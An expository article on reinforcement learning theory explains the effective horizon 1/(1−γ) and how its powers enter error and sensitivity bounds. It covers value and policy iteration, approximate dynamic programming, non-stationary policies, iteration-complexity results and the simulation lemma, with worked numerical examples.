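# The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) and sensitivity bounds in reinforcement learning theory

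## Discounted rewards and the effective horizon

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a program or robot repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many such problems have no natural last step, so the plain sum of the rewards can be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

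Powers of 1/(1−γ) appear throughout the theory. A sensitivity bound is a theorem that limits how much the long-run total reward can change if an engineer misjudges the rewards, trains a controller on an inaccurate simulator or slightly changes the controller's behaviour. The limit usually contains 1/(1−γ), its square or a higher power. The number of samples that a learning algorithm needs grows in a similar way. For γ = 0.99, each extra power makes a bound a hundred times larger, and it is often unclear at first whether an exponent is inherent to the problem or comes only from the proof.

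### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states and A actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A policy could depend on the whole history, but it doesn't need to, because there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*).

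The value function of a policy is the expected discounted reward from a given starting state:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ].

The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the same expectation when the first action is a and the agent follows π from the second step on. The advantage of a, Q(s,a) − V(s), is what the agent gains or loses by taking a once and then going back to π. The advantages in a state average to zero when weighted by π's action probabilities.

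Both functions satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. While it works, the operator can run it gently, which gives a reward of 0.8 per step and breaks the machine with probability 0.01, or hard, which gives a reward of 1 and breaks it with probability 0.05. A broken machine gives no reward and stays broken. Let γ be 0.9 and the policy be "always gentle". A broken machine has value 0, so the Bellman equation for the working state is V = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V, which gives V = 0.8/0.109, or about 7.34. Running the machine hard once and gently from then on has value 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 7.34, or about 7.28. The advantage of "hard" is about −0.06, because the extra 0.2 now does not quite make up for the added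 risk of losing all later rewards.

With γ = 0.5, always running hard becomes the better policy, worth 1.90 compared with 1.58 for always running gently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ near zero short-sighted. In this example, the lower γ changes which policy is better only by reducing the weight on later steps, when the machine might still be working.

### The resolvent

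For a fixed policy the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations, one for each state. Write r for the vector of expected one-step rewards under π, and P_π for the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the policy takes the process from s to s′ in one step. Then

V = r + γP_π V, so (I − γP_π)V = r, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r.

The last step requires the matrix I − γP_π to have an inverse. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give a short proof in *Reinforcement Learning*. Let ‖x‖ be the largest absolute entry of a vector x. Each entry of P_π x is an average of entries of x, so ‖P_π x‖ is at most ‖x‖, and therefore ‖x − γP_π x‖ ≥ ‖x‖ − γ‖x‖ = (1−γ)‖x‖. This is positive for every non-zero x, so I − γP_π sends no non-zero vector to zero. Any square matrix with that property has an inverse.

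The inverse is the resolvent, and a geometric series shows what is in it:

(I − γP_π)⁻¹ = I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + γ³P_π³ + …

Multiplying the right-hand side by I − γP_π cancels everything except I. The matrix P_π^t holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, so the entry of the resolvent in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ from a start in s, where a visit at time t is weighted by γ^t. Each row of P_π^t is a probability distribution, so each row of the resolvent sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Agarwal and colleagues observe that multiplying the resolvent by 1−γ turns each row into a probability distribution over the states that the policy visits.

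Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The resolvent maps any vector of one-step quantities, including errors, whose entries have absolute value at most ε to a vector whose entries have absolute value at most ε/(1−γ). This factor can't be reduced in general, since overstating every reward by 0.01 at γ = 0.99 overstates every value by exactly 1. The first power of 1/(1−γ) in a sensitivity bound usually comes from this ε/(1−γ) bound. Higher powers tend to appear when an argument applies the resolvent more than once, or applies it to something that is already as large as a value.

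### What 1/(1−γ) measures

The row sum gives the most direct interpretation of the effective horizon, as the total discount weight over all steps. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has the same discounted return as one that receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for 1/(1−γ) steps and then nothing. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* introduce the term alongside the bound of 1/(1−γ) on the return.

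The discount factor can also be interpreted as a survival probability. Suppose that rewards are not discounted, but that after each step the process stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The process survives to step k with probability γ^k, so the reward at step k contributes γ^k times its size to the expected total, just as it would under discounting. The expected number of rewards before the process stops is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is again 1/(1−γ). *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) therefore treats the discounted problem as one with a finite, random horizon and regards the usual label "infinite-horizon" as a mistake.

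Under the lifetime reading, γ can also be set from data. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a plant with hourly control decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This gives γ ≈ 0.999998 and an effective horizon of about 491,000 hours, or 56 years, which is the mean lifetime of a plant that fails at that constant rate. A constant failure rate is unrealistic because real equipment wears out, and bad decisions wear it out sooner, whereas γ is the same in every state and for every action. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) makes this objection and also gives a financial interpretation, in which (1−γ)/γ is an interest rate per step, about 1% for γ = 0.99.

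In the third reading, 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps it takes for the weight of a single reward to fall to 1/e, or about 0.368. Physicists would call this the time constant of the decay. It follows because ln γ is close to −(1−γ) when γ is close to 1. The approximation is already decent for short horizons: 0.9^10 is 0.349, 0.99^100 is 0.366 and 0.999^1000 is 0.368.

In many applications, neither a lifetime nor an interest rate determines γ, so someone picks it. *Introductions*, the opening lecture of the University of Alberta's course on reinforcement learning theory, says that one can choose γ by deciding how far ahead the agent should look, but that it is more honest to admit that the discounted objective may not capture the decision problem faithfully. The lecture uses discounting anyway because it makes the mathematics simple. When γ is below 1, returns are finite and the Bellman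 update is a contraction, which means that each update shrinks the distance between any two value estimates to at most γ times what it was.

### How far ahead one has to compute

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is a poor cut-off for rewards. Dropping every reward after the first H loses at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is H = 100, this bound is 36.6, more than a third of the largest possible value of 100.

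To keep the loss below a chosen ε, one needs γ^H/(1−γ) ≤ ε. Solving for H gives

H ≥ log(1/(ε(1−γ))) / log(1/γ),

and since log(1/γ) is at least 1−γ, it is enough to take

H = log(1/(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the simpler formula gives 691 steps and the exact one 688. This truncation length is nearly seven times the effective horizon, although according to the University of Alberta lecture, the literature often calls the truncation length the effective horizon too. Kearns and Singh use the separate term "horizon time" in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, and observe that no algorithm can approach the optimal return in fewer actions than the horizon time.

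Other definitions are looser and fix the share of the total weight that may remain after the horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the time that contains all but a share ε of the weight. For geometric discounting, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up, which gives 230 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses the half-life, which is 69 steps for the same γ. The formula in *MDP Basics*, log(1/ε)/(1−γ), is meant to bound the absolute error but omits the second factor of 1−γ, inside the logarithm. It also gives about 230 steps here, but stopping there can lose almost 10 units of value, so the error is within 0.1 only as a fraction of the maximum value.

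Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use "effective horizon" for a different quantity. Theirs is roughly how many steps an agent must look ahead to find the best next action if it evaluates the states at the end of the search by playing randomly from them.

### Powers and units

The logarithm in the truncation length grows slowly, and theorists often leave such factors out when they compare results. The powers of 1/(1−γ) they cannot leave out:

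| γ | 1/(1−γ) | square | cube | fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies a bound cubic in 1/(1−γ) by a thousand. At γ = 0.999, changing the exponent from three to four also multiplies the bound by a thousand. For a bound on samples, that could be the difference between an afternoon of simulation and about half a year.

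An exponent means little, though, until one knows the units of the error. Two drafts of the same textbook show this well. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every reward by 1−γ inside the definition of value, so that values lie between 0 and 1. With a generative model (a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action requested), the number of samples sufficient to estimate the optimal Q-function to within ε is then, up to a constant and a logarithm,

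SA / ((1−γ) ε²).

The 2022 draft leaves the rewards alone, values run up to 1/(1−γ), and the corresponding bound has (1−γ)³ in the denominator. Nobody lost two powers between the drafts. An error of ε on the unscaled values is an error of (1−γ)ε on the scaled ones, and putting (1−γ)ε in place of ε in the formula above gives

SA / ((1−γ) (1−γ)² ε²) = SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and we want values to within a tenth of their largest possible size. On the scaled values, ε = 0.1 and the factor multiplying SA is 100/0.01 = 10,000. On the unscaled values, ε = 10 and the factor is 1,000,000/100, also 10,000. Requiring ε = 0.1 on the unscaled values means allowing an error of only a thousandth of the full range of 100, which raises the factor to 100 million. Part of the apparent dependence on the horizon therefore comes from fixing the absolute error while the range of values grows. Scaling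 removes that part and leaves one power of 1/(1−γ). Exponents below refer to unscaled values with rewards in [0,1], unless a result is given in other units.

### A two-state example

A simplified version of the machine is enough to test most of these bounds by hand. State 1 pays 1 at every step. After each step the process leaves it with probability p for state 0, which pays 0 for ever. There is nothing to decide, so there is only one policy. Writing V for the value of state 1, the Bellman equation is V = 1 + γ(1−p)V, and hence

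V = 1 / (1 − γ(1−p)).

The first row of the resolvent, for a start in state 1, has the entries 1/(1−γ(1−p)) for state 1 and γp/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−p))) for state 0. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 these are 50.25 and 49.75, which add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100. The process therefore spends about half of its discounted time in state 0, where the reward is zero.

| p | V at γ = 0.9 | V at γ = 0.99 | V at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
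| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91.0 | 500.3 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

The formula depends on γ and p only through the product γ(1−p), so leaving state 1 has the same effect as extra discounting. In the lifetime interpretation, the lifetime can now end in two ways, through discounting or by leaving state 1. The formula also implies that V can never exceed 1/p. When p is 0.1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the effective horizon ten times longer but increases the value of state 1 by less than a tenth. The general bound of 1/(1−γ) still holds in this case, but it is too loose to be of much use.

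Errors in p also affect the value unevenly. Suppose γ is 0.99 and someone estimates p as 0.01 when it is really 0.02. The estimated value is 50.3 and the true value is 33.6, a gap of almost 17. An error of the same size, between 0.10 and 0.11, changes the value only from 9.2 to 8.4. The derivative of V with respect to p has the square of 1 − γ(1−p) in its denominator, so V is much more sensitive to p when the process rarely leaves state 1.

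## From the 1960s to the 1990s: errors in value functions

The resolvent applies to one fixed policy. Finding the best policy requires taking a maximum over actions in every state, which makes the Bellman equation nonlinear, so there is no longer a single matrix to invert. In the 1960s researchers recovered the factor 1/(1−γ) from a weaker property that still holds with the maximum.

### Contraction

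The Bellman operator T takes any guess V at the values and looks one step further ahead:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The optimal value function V* satisfies TV* = V*. In 1965 David Blackwell gave two conditions that make an operator of this kind a contraction. Raising V in some states must never lower TV anywhere, and adding a constant c to V in every state must add no more than γc to TV. The Bellman operator meets both, the second with equality. Now take two guesses V and W and let c = ‖V − W‖ be their largest difference in any state. Then V ≤ W + c everywhere, so TV ≤ TW + γc. The same holds with V and W swapped, and therefore

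‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

Belomestny and colleagues get the same inequality directly for the operator of a fixed policy, because the two outputs differ by γ times an average of the differences between the inputs. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, V* is then the only fixed point of T, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. Eric Denardo built a general theory of dynamic programming on this contraction property in 1967.

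Value iteration applies T repeatedly, sweeping over all states each time. Starting from V₀ = 0, the error is at most 1/(1−γ), and each sweep multiplies it by at most γ, so after k sweeps it is at most γ^k/(1−γ). Dropping all rewards after the first k gives the same bound, because V_k is the best return available in k steps. Therefore log(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ) sweeps, the same number as the truncation length, guarantee an error of at most ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is 691 sweeps.

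A second consequence concerns a guess V of unknown quality. Nobody can measure its distance from V* without knowing V*, but one more sweep reveals the Bellman residual δ = ‖TV − V‖. By the triangle inequality,

‖V* − V‖ ≤ ‖TV* − TV‖ + ‖TV − V‖ ≤ γ‖V* − V‖ + δ,

and so ‖V* − V‖ ≤ δ/(1−γ). Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, credit this bound to Evan Porteus (1971). It can hold with equality. If V is too low by 10 in every state and γ is 0.99, a sweep changes each entry by only 0.1. A program that stops once its values change by less than 0.1 may thus still be off by almost 10, although an error that is the same in all states does no harm to the choice of actions.

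### Acting on a wrong value function

Suppose an estimate V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, and the agent acts greedily on V̂, always taking the action with the largest r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′). Singh and Yee bound the loss by considering the state where the greedy policy's value falls furthest below V*. Let L be the loss in that state, let a be an optimal action there, and let b be the greedy action.

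Judged by V̂, b looks at least as good as a. Putting V* in place of V̂ changes each side of that comparison by at most γε, so taking b once and behaving optimally afterwards costs at most 2γε. The agent does not behave optimally afterwards, though. It keeps acting greedily, and its loss from the next state on is at most L, discounted by γ. Hence

L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 19.8, about a fifth of the largest possible value. Dimitri Bertsekas had already published the result in a 1987 textbook, and Singh and Yee tightened it by a factor of γ. If the agent has an estimate of Q* with error ε, their bound is 2ε/(1−γ), or 20 here. The γ in the numerator disappears because the error affects the comparison of actions directly, without first being discounted.

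A policy with a small loss can still fail at its task. Singh and Yee warn about this for tasks whose only purpose is to reach a goal. If the goal is worth 1 and is 50 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 the optimal policy has a value of about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005.

Two states are enough to attain the greedy bound. The example below is the smallest case of a construction by Scherrer (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, with a constant added to the rewards so that none is negative. In state A the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or leave for state B, for a reward of 0.198. State B pays 0.198 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.99 both states have an optimal value of 19.8. Let the estimates be 19.9 for A and 19.7 for B, each off by 0.1. Then

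- staying looks worth 0 + 0.99 × 19.9 = 19.701,
- leaving looks worth 0.198 + 0.99 × 19.7 = 19.701.

The two actions tie. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of staying will do so at every later step too, since its situation never changes, and it receives no reward. It loses 19.8, exactly the bound. The example doesn't need an exact tie. If staying gave a reward of 0.001, the agent would strictly prefer it and lose 19.7. The factor 1/(1−γ) comes from repetition here. Each wrong choice loses only 0.198, but the policy repeats it for the whole effective horizon.

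In practice one knows the residual δ, not ε. Substituting δ/(1−γ) for ε gives a loss of at most 2γδ/(1−γ)², which is 1,980 for δ = 0.1. The second factor of 1/(1−γ) is an artifact of this analysis. Let π be greedy for V, and let T_π be the Bellman operator of that fixed policy. Since π is greedy, T_πV equals TV, so V has the same residual δ under both operators. Applying the residual bound to each operator shows that V is within δ/(1−γ) of both V* and the true value of π. The loss is therefore at most 2δ/(1−γ), or 20 in the same example. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *$Q^*$ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a finer version, with residuals averaged over the states that the policies visit, and credit the maximum-norm version to a 1993 report by Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird.

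### Errors at every sweep

In large problems a program can rarely apply T exactly. It might fit a neural network to the output of each sweep, and then a fresh error enters every time. Approximate value iteration computes V_k = TV_{k−1} + e_k, where no entry of e_k exceeds ε in size. The standard limit on the loss of the resulting policies, from Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis's 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, is

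2γε/(1−γ)²

as the number of sweeps grows. Contraction gives the first factor, since each sweep shrinks the old error by γ and adds up to ε:

‖V* − V_k‖ ≤ γ‖V* − V_{k−1}‖ + ε.

In the long run the error is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). Applying the greedy bound to an estimate with that error introduces the other factor of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the accumulated error can reach 10 and the bound on the loss is 1,980. This bound is useless because no value exceeds 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the error of every sweep would have to stay below about 0.0005, or one part in 200,000 of the range of values.

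Approximate policy iteration obeys the same limit, with the factors arising in the opposite order. This algorithm estimates the value of its current policy π to within ε and then moves to a policy π′ that is greedy for the estimate. Without errors, π′ would be at least as good as π. With them, it can fall behind by up to 2γε at each step, and in total by up to 2γε/(1−γ). If L and L′ are the losses of π and π′ relative to the optimum, this leads to

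L′ ≤ γL + 2γε + γ · 2γε/(1−γ) = γL + 2γε/(1−γ).

The first term is the old loss after one step of planning, the second is the new policy's mistake in the current step, and the third is the discounted loss from following π′ instead of π from the next step on. Applying the inequality over many iterations adds another factor of 1/(1−γ) to the bound.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had an example that attains the bound for policy iteration, and Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the same example works for value iteration. Many people had thought the bound pessimistic because its constant is so large. The example's states 1, 2, 3, … lie on a line. In every state but the first, the agent can move one state down without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, which grows along the line towards 2γε/(1−γ).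 The best policy always moves. Value iteration starts from the correct values, but sweep k underestimates state k by ε and overestimates state k+1 by ε. These errors travel up the line with the values, so they add up. After k sweeps, state k is too low by ε(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) and state k+1 is too high by the same amount. These states correspond to B and A in the two-state example, with the error ε replaced by one that approaches ε/(1−γ) as k grows. Staying in state k+1 then has the same estimated value as moving, so a greedy policy can stay there and incur the penalty forever.

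The penalties must fit within the allowed range of rewards. With a range of 1, the example works as long as 2γε/(1−γ) is at most 1, which is equivalent to the bound not exceeding 1/(1−γ), the largest possible loss. The bound is therefore sharp whenever it is informative. At γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.005 per sweep, the loss approaches 99 out of a possible 100.

The same example shows why the easier residual bound doesn't give a better guarantee for value iteration. Each sweep makes an error of only ε, yet the residual of V_k grows towards (1+γ)ε/(1−γ), because one further exact sweep would turn the overestimate in state k+1 into an underestimate γ times as large. Xie and Jiang point out that methods such as fitted Q-iteration, the theoretical model for deep Q-networks, do not control the Bellman error, contrary to a common belief. If the estimates happen to converge, the residual of their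 limit is at most ε, and the bound on the policy's loss needs only one factor of 1/(1−γ). Xie and Jiang credit Rémi Munos with this observation. They also analyse two methods that search for a Q-function with a small estimated Bellman error. These methods return an ordinary stationary policy, and their error bounds have one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ) than the bound for fitted Q-iteration. However, they need a second class of functions, because the squared error measured on sampled next states overestimates the squared residual.

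The bound on a policy's loss also depends on how the error is measured. Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, studies value iteration that groups states and assigns one value to each group. Let η be the smallest error relative to V* that any such function can have. The method converges, but the best bound on the loss of its policy is 4γη/(1−γ)². This bound is sharp if the algorithm weights all states in a group equally. If it weights them by how often the resulting policy visits them in the long run, the average loss over those visits is at most 2γη/(1−γ). A solution with such weights may not exist, and Van Roy fixes this by adding a little random exploration to the policy. Averaging doesn't remove the square by itself. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, list bounds for approximate policy iteration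 that use an average error instead of the worst-case one but still contain 1/(1−γ)², multiplied by a further constant for the mismatch between the training data and the states that policies visit.

### Cycling through recent policies

In the example on the line, each greedy policy makes its mistake in a different state. The newest policy stays in state k+1, whereas the previous one moves from there to state k. If the agent starts in state k+1 and alternates between the two, it incurs the penalty once before the older policy moves it to state k, and it incurs no penalty after that. Alternating therefore reduces the loss from 99 to 0.99.

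Scherrer and Lesner turn this into a general method. Their agent takes its first action from the newest policy, the second from the one before, and so on through the last m policies, and then starts again with the newest. The loss of this periodic policy is at most

2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m))

in the limit of many sweeps. With m = 1 this is the old bound. Larger m makes the second factor harmless:

| Policies in the cycle | Bound on the loss for γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 |
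|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 |
| 10 | 207 |
| 100 | 31.2 |
| 500 | 19.9 |

A cycle as long as the effective horizon already brings the bound down to about 3.16γε/(1−γ). The proof uses the fact that value iteration computed its latest estimate by applying these m policies, one per sweep. The estimate therefore differs from the periodic policy's true value for only two reasons. One is the errors of those sweeps, which add up to less than ε/(1−γ). The other is any difference in value more than m steps ahead, which the discount multiplies by γ^m. The newest policy alone isn't connected to the estimate in this way, because value iteration used it for only one sweep.

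For value iteration, the change requires no extra computation because only the output differs. For policy iteration, the algorithm must evaluate the periodic policy in each round. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, extend the bound to a family of algorithms between the two and prove that it is tight for every cycle length. Their worst case modifies the line so that the penalized action moves the agent m−1 states up. The other policies in the cycle then move the agent back down to where it started, just before the bad policy is applied again.

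A policy that changes over time can help even though some stationary policy is optimal. Lesner and Scherrer explain this with a finite problem. If one ignores all rewards after step T and plans backwards from there, one gets a separate policy for each number of steps remaining. An error of ε in each stage of the planning then causes a total loss of at most 2ε(1−γ^T)/(1−γ), with a single factor of 1/(1−γ), and the ignored rewards add at most γ^T/(1−γ). The square of that factor comes from using one policy in place of the whole sequence. Xie and Jiang believe the idea did not catch on in practice because it requires storing about 100 policies at γ = 0.99.

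### Exact planning and the count of iterations

Without approximation errors, a second factor of 1/(1−γ) adds little computation. To guarantee that the greedy policy loses at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99, value iteration must reach an accuracy of about 0.0005 instead of 0.1. This only raises the number of sweeps from 691 to about 1,220, because that number depends logarithmically on the accuracy.

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, can stop at an exactly optimal policy. It computes the value of the current policy by solving the linear Bellman equation, switches to the action with the highest advantage in every state where some action has a positive advantage, and repeats. The new policy's value is at least T applied to the old value, so the loss after each round is at most γ times the loss before it. Scherrer (2013) points out in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the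 Complexity of Policy Iteration* that log(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ) rounds are therefore enough for an ε-optimal policy, as for value iteration. In practice, policy iteration usually needs far fewer.

To bound the number of rounds until exact optimality, one can show that bad actions drop out for good. Compare each choice of the starting policy with the best choice, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and let g be the largest such shortfall in any state. The starting policy loses at most g/(1−γ) in total, so after k rounds the loss is at most γ^k g/(1−γ). Once this is less than g, no later policy can contain the action responsible for g, because that action alone would cost g. At γ = 0.99 this takes at most 461 rounds. Then the argument starts again from the current policy, and since there are only S(A−1) actions to eliminate, policy iteration ends after at most

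S(A−1) ⌈ log(1/(1−γ)) / (1−γ) ⌉

rounds. Yinyu Ye had proved the first bound of this type in 2011, using linear programming, and Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick had improved it in 2013. For 100 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99 the progress looks like this:

| Bound | Rounds of policy iteration |
|---|---|
| Ye | 55 million |
| Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick | 462,000 |
| Scherrer | 184,400 |

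All three make policy iteration strongly polynomial for a fixed γ, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in S and A and does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) extends this to problems where the transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals and the planner plans for the worst case within those intervals.

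When γ is part of the input, a bound that is polynomial in 1/(1−γ) can be exponential in the length of the input. For example, writing down γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about 50 binary digits, but its effective horizon is about 10¹⁵. In 2010, John Fearnley constructed MDPs on which Howard's rule needs exponentially many rounds without discounting, and in 2012 Romain Hollanders and colleagues argued that the same happens for γ close enough to 1. So no analysis of Howard's rule can remove the factor 1/(1−γ) and leave a polynomial bound. Some bounds do not depend on γ, but they are exponential in the number of states. Mansour and Singh proved one of order A^S/S in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (1999, posted online in 2013), and Hollanders and colleagues improved its constant in *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (2014). With 100 states and 2 actions, the leading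 term of the improved bound is about 2.5 × 10²⁸ rounds.

For deterministic MDPs, in which every action leads to a single known state, Ian Post and Ye showed that policy iteration with Dantzig's rule needs only polynomially many rounds, whatever γ is. This rule switches one action per round, in the state with the largest advantage. Scherrer extended the result to random transitions, provided that no policy spends too long in states it will eventually leave for good or takes too long to return to the others. The same proof does not work for Howard's rule, because several simultaneous switches can interfere and leave little improvement. Hansen nevertheless conjectured in 2012 that on deterministic MDPs Howard's rule never needs more rounds than there are state-action pairs. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found examples where the number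 of rounds grows with the square of the number of states, which was still compatible with the conjecture.

In September 2026, *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* refuted it with examples that need exponentially many rounds. Switching everything at once has a guarantee that is better by a factor of about S when γ is fixed, but far worse on deterministic problems when γ may approach 1.

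These worst cases may disappear when the input changes slightly. Smoothed analysis tests this by adding a little random noise to the input and measuring an algorithm's average running time. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, give policy iteration algorithms that are polynomial in this sense for deterministic discounted games, where two opponents control the moves. For general MDPs, which allow random transitions, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) cites a 2023 lower bound showing that noise does not make policy iteration polynomial. The difficulty comes from the algorithm rather than the problem, since linear programming solves any discounted MDP in time polynomial in the length of the input, including the digits of γ.

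## 1998 to 2002: errors in the model and changes of policy

Value iteration and policy iteration require the rewards and transition probabilities. An agent that learns from experience has only estimates of them, so it plans for an MDP that differs from the one it acts in. Bounding the effect of this difference requires comparing the same policy in two MDPs. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh did this in 1998 with what they called the simulation lemma, and published the full version in 2002. Also in 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford published an exact formula for comparing two policies in the same MDP.

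### One policy in two MDPs

Fix a policy, and let P be its true transition matrix and P̂ the estimated one. Suppose for now that the rewards r are correct. The true and estimated values satisfy V = r + γPV and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding and subtracting γPV̂, gives

V̂ − V = γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γP(V̂ − V).

Now move the last term to the left and apply the resolvent:

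V̂ − V = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V̂.

This identity is exact. The vector (P̂ − P)V̂ is the error in the expected value of the next state, and the resolvent adds up these one-step errors over the states that the true process visits.

Let ε_T be the largest total difference between a row of P̂ and the same row of P, adding the absolute differences over all next states. Moving a probability of 0.01 from one next state to another therefore counts as 0.02. Each row of P̂ − P sums to zero, so subtracting a constant from every entry of V̂ doesn't change the product. The entries of V̂ lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and after subtracting the midpoint they have absolute value at most 1/(2(1−γ)). The one-step error is then at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)), and the resolvent multiplies it by at most 1/(1−γ). If the rewards are also wrong, by up to ε_R, they add at most ε_R/(1−γ). Together this is the simulation lemma in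 its modern form:

|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

A reward error changes the return by at most ε_R at each step. A transition error can, at every step, send the process to a state whose value is lower by up to 1/(1−γ). Transition errors therefore contribute two factors of 1/(1−γ), one because they accumulate over time and the other because of the size of the state values.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, a true leaving probability of 0.02 and an estimate of 0.01, the true process makes 33.6 discounted visits to state 1, and leaving that state forfeits an estimated value of 50.3. The identity gives 0.99 × 0.01 × 33.6 × 50.3, or about 16.7, which is the gap found earlier. The lemma uses 100 for both the visits and the value, which gives a bound of 99. If the true and estimated probabilities are 0.11 and 0.10 instead, the bound is still 99, but the visits fall to 8.4, the value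 falls to 9.2, and the real gap is 0.76.

Applying the simulation lemma twice bounds the loss from planning in an estimated MDP. Let π* be the optimal policy of the true MDP and π̂ the optimal policy of the estimated one. The value of each policy differs between the two MDPs by at most the simulation bound. Since π̂ is at least as good as π* in the estimated MDP, it loses at most twice that bound in the true one. One could also treat the estimated Q-function as an approximation of Q* and apply the greedy-policy bound, but that would add a third factor of 1/(1−γ). Using the lemma directly avoids this factor because the lemma holds for every policy, including the one the planner picks.

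### The original lemma and its purpose

Kearns and Singh needed the lemma for E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), an algorithm for an agent that can't restart or jump to a state of its choice. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs were asymptotic, but Kearns and Singh proved polynomial bounds on the number of actions and the computation time E³ needs.

The algorithm treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. It builds an estimated MDP from the known states and merges all others into a single absorbing state without reward. Then it plans twice, once to collect reward and once to reach the absorbing state. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan is nearly optimal or the second has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state within the horizon time. The simulation lemma justifies using plans made in the estimated MDP.

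Their version requires much more accuracy than the modern one. For values within ε, every reward and every single transition probability must be accurate to about

( ε / (S·T·G) )²,

where T is the horizon time and G the largest possible return over T steps. Both are roughly 1/(1−γ) if one ignores logarithms, so the requirement is about (ε(1−γ)²/S)². For 10 states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, a tenth of the largest value, this is 10⁻⁸ up to a constant. The modern lemma needs only about 2 × 10⁻⁴, since errors of that size in 10 entries add up to an ε_T of 0.002.

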